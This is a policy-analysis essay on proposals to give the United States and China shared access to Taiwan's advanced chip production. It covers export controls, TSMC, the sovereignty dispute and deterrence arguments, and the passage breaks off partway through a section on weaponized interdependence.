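# Taiwan as a Global Commons for Advanced Semiconductors: The Proposals and Their Conditions

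## Taiwan's chip industry, the export controls and the dispute over the island

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the south-eastern coast of China. Its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, which are logic chips produced with the newest manufacturing processes. These chips include the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). China claims the island as its territory. The United States supplies most of Taiwan's weapons. It also keeps most of the best AI chips from China through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods or technology to certain buyers without a government licence.

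Some writers have proposed that the United States and China both have secure access to Taiwan's chip industry, under a shared or neutral status, so that neither has reason to fight over it or to cut the other off from it. These shared-access arrangements are sometimes called a "global commons" for chips. To judge them, a reader needs to know how the chips are made, how American law applies to factories in Taiwan, and what Beijing, Washington and Taipei disagree about.

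### How an AI chip is made

Making a chip starts at a design company. Nvidia, the American firm whose processors lead the AI market, owns no chip factories, so the industry calls it "fabless". *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing* (Schell, Diamond and Ellis), the introduction to a 2023 study of the chip trade and the Taiwan Strait, defines a fabless company as one that designs its own chips and contracts out the production. Nvidia's engineers lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, using specialised software that comes largely from American suppliers.

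A fab, or chip fabrication plant, then builds the design in silicon. Machines coat a thin disc of silicon (a wafer) with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern in and deposit new material on top, repeating the process layer by layer for months. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even a well-run fab spoils some of the chips on each wafer, and the share that work (the yield) largely determines the cost of each working chip.

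Chip manufacturers label each generation of their process with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer process and usually more computing for the same electricity, though the number no longer measures any particular feature of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300, two well-known families of AI processors, belong to the 5-nanometre generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

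A finished logic chip needs memory beside it to work as an AI processor. Ordinary memory chips can't supply data fast enough, so AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, a vertical stack of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only companies that make it. In the last main step, advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the logic and the memory stacks close together so that data can pass between them quickly. The best-known method is CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), which belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC.

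No country has every stage of chip production. Schell and his co-authors place most design and software in the United States, the manufacturing machines in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, fabrication and packaging in Taiwan and South Korea, and much of the testing and final assembly in China and South-East Asia. An industry executive told their working group that the inputs of a typical finished chip may cross borders hundreds of times. So an agreement that only opened Taiwan's fabs to a buyer would give that buyer one step of the process. The buyer would still need a competitive design and high-bandwidth memory.

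### Why production gathered in Taiwan

Taiwan's position depends on the foundry business, manufacturing chips that other companies design, which TSMC invented after its founding in 1987. Before TSMC, most chip firms ran their own factories, and small designers had to rent capacity from potential rivals. TSMC promised never to sell chips under its own name, and it still describes that promise in its annual report as the basis of its customers' trust. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

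The arrangement suited both the United States and Taiwan. Many American companies put their money into design and left the enormous cost of fabs to others. Schell and colleagues report that the United States made 37% of the world's chips in 1999 and 12% by the time they wrote. Taiwan meanwhile built up the companies and workforce that a fab needs around it. *All-In on AI* (2026), an analysis from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, counts more than 300 companies on the island across design, fabrication, packaging and testing. It attributes the industry's efficiency to their closeness and to a steady supply of workers with rare skills. A rival can buy the same machines but cannot so easily reproduce this cluster of companies.

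Taiwan's dominance depends on what one counts. The usual figure for its share of the most advanced logic chips is about 90%, which the Stimson Center repeats for 2026 without giving a source. Schell and colleagues already put the share above 90% in 2023, before TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips at its first new fab in Arizona. The figure is probably still about right, since a single new fab is small beside the Taiwanese total, but it is a rough estimate.

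TSMC's share of the wider foundry business is better established, although two very different figures are in use. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce that the company had 69.9% of the global foundry market in 2025, up from 64.4% a year before. TSMC puts its share at 40%, up from 34%. Both figures use the same sales, about $122 billion, but TSMC divides them by a market of $305 billion that includes packaging, testing, mask-making and the output of companies that manufacture their own designs. TrendForce's narrower market comes to about $175 billion.

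TSMC now earns most of its wafer revenue from advanced chips. TSMC (2026) reported that processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 77% of this revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 74% for the whole of 2025. The share was 79% in the third quarter, according to an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (黃, 2026). High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, made up 68% of total revenue in that quarter.

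Most of this production is likely to stay on the island for some years. TSMC's fabs in mainland China, in Nanjing and Shanghai, concentrate on the much older 16- and 28-nanometre generations (TrendForce, *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split*, 2026), so they do not solve the problem for China. In October 2026 TSMC said it would build 13 plants for advanced fabrication and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese financial site's report on the company's earnings call.

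Companies headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Those in China accounted for 9%, the rest of Asia excluding Japan for another 9%, Japan for 4%, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together for 3%. These figures are based on where the customer is headquartered, not where the chips end up, so a processor that Nvidia orders and then sells to a buyer in Singapore counts as North American. Nvidia alone reportedly provided 19% of the year's revenue.

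### How US export controls reach a Taiwanese factory

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. The foreign direct product rule lets it apply that requirement in Taiwan. An AI processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a designer in Shanghai can fall under US law even if it contains no American parts. The rule applies if the chip is of a listed type, is bound for a listed destination or buyer, and was produced either with American technology or software or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology. Every advanced fab relies on American equipment, so in practice the rule covers every advanced AI chip. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* describes the rule as applying to any product that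 uses "a certain amount of US technology". That confuses it with a separate test, which is based on how much of a product's value is American content. Removing every American component would not exempt a chip from the foreign direct product rule.

Washington has revised the controls many times since, and in December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory. They have limited China's access to advanced chips without ending China's business with TSMC. According to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), Chinese customers' share of revenue fell from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. But total revenue grew by more than a third, so sales to Chinese customers rose slightly, from roughly $10 billion to $11 billion. Chinese companies can still order chips that fall below the limits, and the Global Taiwan Institute found that most Taiwanese chip firms other than TSMC either make nothing the controls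 cover or have permission to continue as before.

The controls also don't stop everything they cover. TSMC cut off Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that Washington had blacklisted, but TSMC's AI chips still reached Huawei through intermediaries. The Taipei Times (2025) quotes TSMC as saying that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who finally uses its chips. A foundry knows who placed an order, but it often has to rely on that customer's word about who will use the chips.

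### The dispute over the island

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945. The government of the Republic of China then took over the island, and retreated there in 1949 after losing the civil war on the mainland to the Communists. The People's Republic of China, which the Communists founded that year, has never governed Taiwan. The island's official name is still the Republic of China, and its people have elected their president and legislature since the 1990s. Taiwan has its own army, currency and courts.

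Beijing's one-China principle holds that there is only one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. Beijing therefore considers the island's status an internal affair in which foreign governments have no standing. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has called reunification a historical task that "must be fulfilled", and Beijing has never renounced the use of force. It has offered Taiwan "one country, two systems", the formula under which Hong Kong returned to Chinese rule in 1997. Schell and colleagues write that few Taiwanese have much confidence in that formula after the crackdown on free speech and assembly in Hong Kong, and that an overwhelming majority prefer to keep things as they are.

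The US one-China policy differs from Beijing's one-China principle on the status of Taiwan. When the United States opened diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1979, it recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, but it agreed only to "acknowledge" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. It has never endorsed Beijing's claim to sovereignty over the island, nor has it recognised Taiwan as a separate state. It insists that the two sides settle the question peacefully.

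The United States is similarly noncommittal about whether it would go to war over Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, provides for the sale of defensive arms to the island and declares that any attempt to decide its future by force, boycott or embargo would be of grave concern to the United States. It does not commit the United States to fight. Successive administrations have deliberately left the matter open, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter Beijing from attacking by making it fear American intervention, without making Taipei so sure of that intervention that it declares formal independence. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time officials explained that the policy had not changed.

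Taiwan governs itself but has little formal international recognition. The United Nations gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971, and only about a dozen states now have formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. Most others, including the United States, deal with it through nominally unofficial offices. This makes a shared-access arrangement awkward from the outset, because Beijing refuses to treat the authority that actually governs the fabs as a government, and Washington does not formally recognise it.

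The dispute over Taiwan began nearly four decades before TSMC was founded, but chips have raised its stakes. They have also led to the "silicon shield" argument that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack.

### Two meanings of "global commons"

In law, a global commons is an area outside any state's sovereignty and open to all. The high seas are the standard example. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may validly claim any part of them, and ships of every country may sail there. Outer space has a similar status under a 1967 treaty, which forbids national appropriation of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Antarctica is usually counted as a global commons too, although seven states claim parts of it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 sets those claims aside without cancelling them.

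Taiwan's chip industry meets no part of this definition. The fabs are on land that Taiwan's government administers and China claims, and they belong to a company with shareholders in Taipei and New York. Writers on Taiwan who call the industry a global commons use the term loosely, to mean chip production that rival powers may all use.

The loose sense of "commons" hides an economic difference as well as a legal one. Economists sort goods by whether a supplier can keep people from using them, and by whether one person's use leaves less for others. Ocean fish are a classic commons problem because boats are hard to keep out and each catch leaves fewer fish. One person's use of a chip also leaves less for others, but suppliers can keep people from using chips. A processor in a data centre in Virginia is not available to a laboratory in Beijing, and although two customers can rent time on the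 same processor over the internet, they cannot both have its full capacity in the same hour. Fabs have the same limit, since a wafer used for Nvidia's design cannot be used for another company's. Adding capacity is slow. An additional 3-nanometre fab that TSMC announced in October 2026 for the southern city of Tainan will not begin volume production until the first half of 2028.

Excluding a buyer, on the other hand, is easier than policing an ocean. TSMC can decline an order, and the US government can refuse a licence, as it has done to Chinese buyers since 2022, though some restricted chips have still reached them. Unlike the open sea, chips are not common to all by nature. Calling them a commons describes a policy of access that somebody would have to grant, fund and maintain, and that either government could later withdraw.

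## Who has proposed shared access to Taiwan's chips, and what each version asks for

No one seems to have set out a complete policy for sharing access to Taiwan's chips under the name "global commons". The Taipei Times used the phrase in March 2025 when it recalled China's assurances that it would not interfere with free access to the global commons, but it was not writing about chips. Here the label covers several overlapping proposals. Most would give China access to some of Taiwan's chip output, or preserve the access it has, and all leave out much of what a complete arrangement would need.

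The proposals also mean different things by access. A Chinese company could buy finished processors, such as Nvidia's H200. An American company would then be involved in every sale, so Washington could decide model by model what China gets. A Chinese company could also send its own designs to TSMC, as Huawei once did, and compete with Nvidia for the same wafers. Or it could buy the machines TSMC uses and try to do without Taiwan. Selling China those machines would eventually remove its reason to care about access to the island. A proposal to "ease the controls" could involve any of these, and its effect on Taiwan depends heavily on which.

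### Easing the controls as part of AI diplomacy

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin have written several of the proposals, together and separately. Triolo spent more than 25 years in the US government and now leads technology policy work at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he advises companies on Chinese regulation and politics. Graylin is a technology executive who was China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC from 2016 to 2023.

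*There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (Graylin and Triolo, 2025) appeared in MIT Technology Review on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. Graylin and Triolo made seven recommendations, nearly all about AI policy in general. They asked the US and Chinese governments to stop treating AI mainly as a military asset, to agree on common safety standards and to work together against misuse by criminals and extremists. They also wanted joint research modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share the cost of equipment.

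Graylin and Triolo mention trade restrictions only once, under their recommendation on building trust, where they suggest reducing "import restrictions for civilian AI use cases" so that the two countries can go on to discuss deeper cooperation. They presumably meant American export controls, which are mostly what keeps advanced chips out of China. They name Taiwan and TSMC only as reasons why the rivalry is dangerous, and propose no terms for TSMC's output or for the island. The article argues for cooperation on AI, with easier trade as an early gesture.

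Triolo was more specific a few months later, in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He proposed a standing US-China mechanism to discuss AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. As a confidence-building measure, the talks could include looser controls on the hardware used for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. The obvious candidate was Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with earlier export limits that Washington barred from China in April 2025.

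In return, Triolo wants China to join the international effort to make AI safe. He would revive the process Britain began at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit, with full Chinese participation and Britain as mediator. He would use it to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Chinese companies would join the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. He would also push every developer to publish its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would mainly affect American companies, because the leading ones keep their weights secret while many Chinese companies already publish theirs. Triolo names only inference hardware as a possible concession, which would leave the controls on the most powerful training chips in place.

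The offer relies on a distinction between chips for inference and chips for training, which is a problem because many AI processors can do both jobs, and a buyer with enough of them can train on chips sold for inference. Triolo also reports that supporters of the controls saw the H20 as the last chokepoint in hardware, because inference turns chatbots into systems that reason and act for their users. If they are right, the concession is much larger than the phrase "confidence-building measure" suggests, and whether it is worth making depends on what one thinks China would do with the extra capacity.

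Triolo writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. Graylin agrees that they are commercial rivals with no master plan, but adds that the Chinese state can still direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. A processor sold to a civilian company today could therefore serve the state later, and neither explains how a seller would prevent this.

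Graylin would nonetheless go further than Triolo. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), he recommends narrowing the controls to "genuine military and CBRNE threats" and opening everything else to trade. CBRNE usually stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, though Graylin's expansion replaces "chemical" with "cyber". He does not make the change conditional on any Chinese concession, but he pairs it with new channels between the two governments on AI safety, which he thinks both need anyway.

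Graylin described what those channels might carry in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 interview. Hotlines would help each government avoid mistaking a terrorist attack for an attack by the other. The governments would warn each other of security holes in banks and power grids. Makers of machines that synthesise viruses and proteins, most of them Chinese or American, would block dangerous recipes. Laboratories would pool their computing to build one very capable model, which companies could adapt for their customers. Graylin had made a broader version of the case in "Beyond Rivalry", an essay in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). An AI-written summary that Greenwood (2025) published describes a two-track plan in which the countries would compete in commercial applications and defence, and cooperate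 on safety, standards, energy and open science.

Graylin's argument draws on the stag hunt from game theory, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag alone by pursuing a superintelligence that would give it lasting dominance, while China collects hares by putting good-enough AI into its factories and services. He wants both countries to start with practical uses like China's, then pursue superintelligence together once they understand the risks better.

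He concedes that national security is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. The argument is weakest here, because chips belong to both games. The same processor can run a hospital's records or help design a weapon, so a government cannot cooperate over the first use and compete over the second unless it knows what the buyer is doing. TSMC chips have reached Huawei through intermediaries, which shows how hard that is to know.

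Graylin's version has another difficulty as a plan for Taiwan, which neither the essay nor the interview discusses. He objects that the controls have spread from chips to lithography machines, design software and high-bandwidth memory, so his narrower rules would seem to free the machines too. He admits that the limits on machines have held back Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, leaving Chinese alternatives one or two generations behind the best Western products. He also accepts that some controls could buy time if the two countries ever fought. If China could buy the machines freely, it would eventually need Taiwan less. That may help trade and Chinese chipmakers, but it works against an arrangement that relies on both powers wanting the same factories to stay open.

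The writer Sebastian Mallaby proposes the most explicit bargain. The United States would scrap its chip controls, and China would join it in keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states, according to *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, Financial Radars' summary of his argument. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and most other states agreed not to acquire any. Mallaby reasons that the controls cannot stop China from building powerful AI, since its models are only months behind, so Washington would lose little by lifting them.

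But if the controls barely hold China back, Beijing has little reason to offer much in return for lifting them. If they do hold China back, lifting them is worth more to Beijing but also means giving up a useful restraint. The bargain makes most sense somewhere in between, or if China wants a non-proliferation deal for its own reasons. Mallaby found some sign of this, as Chinese executives and scholars told him they were worried about AI safety.

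Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed almost the reverse order. In a 2024 essay that Triolo quotes at length, Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI to countries that supported it. Its worst adversaries would be isolated until they were better off accepting the same offer and no longer competing with the coalition. China might also get access under this plan, but only at the end and on the coalition's terms.

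Triolo replies that no great power would wait quietly for that day. Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI on chips made there. Amodei has not changed his mind. At Davos in January 2026, he called sales of advanced chips to China "a big mistake" (quoted from Bloomberg in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). They disagree mainly about timing. Triolo would offer some access early in the hope of cooperation, while Amodei would offer it only as a reward for cooperation.

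### Selling the chips and keeping the machines

Other writers start from Taiwan's safety or from American leverage. They agree that China should keep buying advanced chips from abroad and should not be able to make its own.

Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, made part of the case for shared access as early as December 2022, two months after the main American export controls took effect. In a commentary that the Taipei Times also carried, Hsu (2022) warned that policies which cut China off completely from advanced chips could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". He quoted Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, as saying that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips was not a risk.

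Hsu did not list which chips China should be able to buy or ask for anything in return. He asked American policymakers to be prudent with export controls. He also thought TSMC could move only so much production abroad before Taiwan lost its silicon shield. So his version puts a condition on Washington as well as offering something to Beijing. It fits badly with a later US proposal, reported by Taiwan News, to divide TSMC's production "50-50" between Taiwan and the United States, because that would share the output with only one power.

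In his 2025 article *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, proposed letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC while banning the sale of chipmaking equipment to China. Of the versions here, this comes closest to shared access in the plain sense, because Chinese firms could become customers of the Taiwanese fabs, alongside Nvidia. The equipment ban would still restrict China's means of replacing those fabs. The plan needs no treaty, because the United States could permit the orders by changing its own rules, although it would need Dutch and Japanese help with the equipment ban.

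That help is also uncertain. Triolo writes that the October 2022 controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will, and that both were still resisting parts of the controls in 2025. A total ban on equipment would cost their companies more than the existing rules do.

Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had examined the equipment side of the idea two years earlier in a chapter of the study that Schell and his colleagues introduced. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) asks whether the United States should work with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands to further restrict China's supply of manufacturing equipment and design tools, including those for older chips. He calls this a "jet-engine strategy" because it restricts tools and subsystems but not the finished product. China would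 keep relying on imported chips, and the fear of losing them would give it a reason not to start a war. He warns that the strategy could impose large costs on American and allied companies and might slow progress in chip technology worldwide.

Thompson and Pottinger would let China buy the chips for much the same reason, but a sceptical reader in Beijing would see that the supply is insecure, because it deters war only if the other side can cut it off. That gives China a strong incentive to buy the chips while spending heavily to end its dependence on them, which is roughly what it has done. According to Graylin, Chinese officials called domestic chip companies with offers of money and customers as soon as new American restrictions came in. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had managed to replicate ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography. One machine is a long way from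 a fab that produces chips at volume, but if the report is right, the strategy will work only for a limited time.

American policy has already moved partly in this direction. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to vetted Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US Treasury. Triolo told Kuo (2025), in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, that the decision would let some Chinese developers keep training and running their models on American technology. It would not give them the newer Blackwell processors. According to the programme notes, the policy was contradictory because Washington was now willing to export processors of the 5-nanometre generation while its controls on chipmaking tools were still set at the much older 14- and 16-nanometre generations.

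The contradiction disappears if the aim is to keep China a customer. But Trump did not present the decision as a plan for Taiwan, and it gave China no assurance of supply, because he had allowed the sales in a social media post and could forbid them the same way. His permission was also not enough for sales to go ahead, because Beijing made its companies seek approval before buying. Graylin writes that by the spring of 2026, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that no H200s had been sold.

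The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation, adds monitoring to the same general design in its Biden-era essay *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*. The essay recommends exporting high-end American AI chips without restriction but monitoring them, while chipmaking equipment would stay with Taiwan and US allies. Taken literally, this would let Chinese buyers have the best processors American companies sell, provided that someone could track the chips. It does not offer them orders of their own at TSMC.

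The essay proposes placing these rules under a new technology security alliance because the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, through which member governments coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with military uses, is in its view inadequate. Wassenaar decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it is a poor forum for strict rules on chips. Taiwan is not a member, but an alliance built around the chip trade could hardly exclude it. As a plan for shared access, this version's main weakness is that the United States would lead the alliance, so China would be a customer under rules that its rivals wrote, monitored and could change.

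### Trade terms and the island's status

These proposals concern trade, though some are mainly about AI safety, and none would change who governs Taiwan. Triolo, Graylin and Mallaby would ease the flow of chips alongside cooperation on AI, and they want Beijing's help with dangerous models and terrorists. Thompson and Pottinger want China to have something to lose. None of the five asks Beijing to promise, in exchange for chips, not to attack or blockade the island.

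Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, by contrast recommends political restraint without shared access. It says the United States should ease tensions with Beijing and return to the substance of its one-China policy, partly to gain time to diversify its own chip supplies. It argues that military build-ups and shows of resolve are likely to provoke the war they are meant to prevent. If diversification succeeded, Taiwan's factories would matter less to the United States, whereas shared access would keep both the United States and China interested in them.

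Only the full version of the idea, which combines terms from these writers with others that none of them proposes, would give Taiwan a neutral or shared status. It would assure the United States and China a supply of chips and bind both to leave the island alone. This would demand far more of everyone than the narrower versions. Washington can issue a licence for an H200 by itself, but it could not neutralise Taiwan without others' agreement, and Beijing would have to accept outside obligations about a place it regards as its own territory.

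Taiwan has a small role in the partial versions. Hsu writes from a Taiwanese point of view, and NBR and Pottinger treat the island as a partner in controlling technology. Triolo's mechanism includes only Washington and Beijing, although TSMC makes most of the hardware they would be discussing. Excluding Taiwan may be tolerable when the subject is a licence for one Nvidia processor, but it would be much harder to defend if the two governments were deciding who may buy from the fabs in Tainan or what military status the island should have.

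The table sets out the main terms of each version. A dash means that a point is not among them.

| Version | Chinese access | Status of the island | Limits on AI use | Military restraint | Taiwan's own say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | No complete cut-off from advanced chips | Unchanged | – | Trade as a deterrent, no formal promise | Limits on how far TSMC moves abroad |
| Graylin and Triolo | Fewer restrictions for civilian AI | Unchanged | Common safety standards | Less military emphasis in AI policy | – |
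| Triolo | Chips for running models | Unchanged | Joint testing and talks on AGI | – | – |
| Graylin | Everything outside military and mass-casualty uses, apparently including machines | Unchanged | Safety channels and shared warnings | Hotlines | – |
| Mallaby | All chips, with controls scrapped | Unchanged | Joint strategy against the spread of advanced AI | – | – |
| Thompson | Purchases from TSMC, but no machines | Unchanged | – | Dependence as a deterrent, no formal promise | – |
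| Pottinger | Continued chip imports, fewer tools | Unchanged | – | Threat of lost supply | Partner in the controls |
| NBR | Monitored American chips, but no machines | Unchanged | Monitoring of exported chips | – | Partner in the supply chain |
| Defense Priorities | – | Unchanged, with a return to the one-China policy | – | Fewer American build-ups | – |
| Full shared-access arrangement | Assured supply for both powers | Neutral or shared | Agreed limits with verification | Binding promises by both powers | Consent needed |

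## Whether access for both powers would make war less likely

Supporters of shared access expect it to make war less likely because China would lose something by attacking factories it was using. This is a version of the silicon shield argument. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, writing in Asia Times in late 2025, traces the term to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison. Addison thought the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its supply of computer hardware, much as it had driven Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 when oil was at stake. The idea that China would hold back to protect its own supply came later. Roy says Taiwan supplies about a third of China's semiconductors.

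Export controls leave Addison's version mostly intact, since the United States still needs the fabs and so has a reason to fight for them. They weaken the later version, as Hsu warned, by leaving China with less to lose. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Roger Chifeng Liu of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan treats the shield as something that changes with the rivalry around it. He writes that the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan makes other countries want to protect the island but also tempts them to coerce it or secure its factories for themselves.

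### From shield to target

Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that the export controls could turn Taiwan's chip industry from a deterrent to war into a motive for it. The American lead in AI depends on Taiwanese fabs whose best chips China mostly can't buy. If Beijing came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, it would start to see stopping the fabs as a benefit of war.

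Powers-Riggs and Bresnick diagnose the problem but do not propose a remedy. The case for shared access as a remedy is that if China could buy the chips again, it would have a supply to protect and less reason to fear falling behind.

China has lost access to the best AI processors under the controls, but it still depends on Taiwan for much else that it would lose in a war. For example, Bloomberg Economics (2026), the news company's research arm, notes that TSMC makes most of the chips that Xiaomi, Oppo and other Chinese phone makers buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek.

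The evidence that Chinese AI companies are short of chips is better than the evidence that Chinese leaders are frightened. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite the head of Huawei's cloud business, who admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and report that the AI company DeepSeek delayed a model for lack of it. But they can't tell whether Xi thinks AGI is near. China seems more interested in putting AI into robots and other applications than in pursuing AGI, and its leaders may consider American talk of AGI overblown.

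China has other ways to slow American AI. It has already restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, and Triolo worries in The Cairo Review about pre-emptive cyber or physical attacks on the data centres that train the most advanced models. Such attacks would also be dangerous, but China would lose a great deal by invading Taiwan if its only aim were to delay a rival laboratory.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that a Chinese government that wanted to use a chip cut-off as a weapon would have a reason to do so soon. They doubt that the United States can achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, but in 2025 even chips made there had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. A cut-off would hurt American AI badly until the United States achieves that independence, and less afterwards. The years before 2030 also include Xi's 2027 deadline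 for the army to be ready to invade, a Communist Party congress that may be Xi's last as leader, and elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

The closing window gives China a reason to act soon, but China also gains by waiting. Its forces are growing stronger relative to Taiwan's and America's, and its chip industry is improving. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give further reasons for Xi to hold off, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the army and its lack of combat experience. They also insist that politics will remain Beijing's main consideration whatever happens in AI. So they are describing an extra incentive, which might matter if the decision were already close.

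### A worked example

A simple model shows how close Beijing's decision whether to attack would have to be for access to chips to change it. Suppose that Beijing attacks if V + D is greater than C + A. V is the political value of controlling Taiwan, and D is the gain from denying its chips to the United States. C is the cost of war, including the risk of losing, and A is the value of China's own access to the chips, which war would end. The numbers below are invented.

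| Case | V | D | C | A | V + D | C + A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 60 | 30 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 85 | Attack |
| Shared access | 60 | 10 | 80 | 25 | 70 | 105 | No attack |
| Shared access, higher political value | 100 | 10 | 80 | 25 | 110 | 105 | Attack |
| Shared access, cheaper war | 60 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 70 | 65 | Attack |

With controls in place, Beijing attacks if the political value of Taiwan, V, is above 55, but with shared access it attacks only if V is above 95. Shared access therefore prevents an attack only when V is between 55 and 95.

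In this example, access prevents war only while C stays at 45 or more, so it does not replace military deterrence. If Beijing decides that the United States won't fight, or that Taiwan will fall quickly, C falls below 45 and China attacks despite having the chips, as the last row shows.

The fall in D is probably the least certain number. D would fall only if China feared the American lead less once it could buy the same processors, but the United States might stay ahead because it had more money, more data centres or better researchers. If D stayed at 30 and only A rose, the totals would be 90 against 105, and Beijing would still not attack. That result depends on how narrow the margin was at the start. If V were 80, access would prevent an attack only if it also lowered D.

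### Expectations of trade

Economists and liberals have long hoped that trade makes war too costly, while many realists answer that it makes countries vulnerable. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks either can be right. As Snyder (2015) summarises his theory in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, trade's effect depends on what states expect of future trade and on whether they think dependence will benefit them or expose them. A country that expects to keep buying what it needs has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects to be cut off, it may fight while it is still strong enough.

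Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applied this to Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the main chip controls. His precedent was Japan, which depended on oil that the Americans and British controlled and went to war after the American embargo of 1941. He feared that China might likewise seize Taiwan if it expected to lose the island's chips. He noted that a prominent Chinese economist had already called for an invasion to secure the factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. He advised assuring Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, though not the Dutch machines needed to make them.

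Copeland saw signs of restraint in China's response to a visit to Taiwan that month by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. China fired missiles and held large exercises, but its trade sanctions mainly targeted Taiwanese farm products and did not cover chips. This suggests that dependence affects which goods Beijing will sanction. It is weaker evidence about whether dependence deters invasion, because Beijing might have had many other reasons not to invade that summer.

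Washington then did much of what Copeland had warned against. It cut China off from the most advanced AI chips in October 2022, and four years later China had not attacked. Beijing invested in its own chip industry and restricted mineral exports. So a partial cut-off was not enough to start a war within that time. A wider one might be, and so might the same one if Beijing became convinced that it was losing the AI race.

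The comparison with 1941 also has limits. A processor bought last year still works, whereas a navy burns its oil and must keep buying more. Japan could also hope to capture oilfields and pump from them. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that China could not do the same with TSMC, because an advanced fab needs Dutch machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, they write, its fabs would be a reason to invade.

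This is a good answer to the fear that China would invade to get chips, but it does little to address the fear that China would attack to deny them to the United States, because an attack would only have to stop the fabs from running to do that. Shared access has to address both motives, so the size of D matters more than whether a captured fab could run.

### Dependence as a weapon

In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a Chinese government might distrust the access it was given. They observe that global networks often depend on a few central points. A state with authority over one of these points can gather information about everyone who uses it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange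 international payments.

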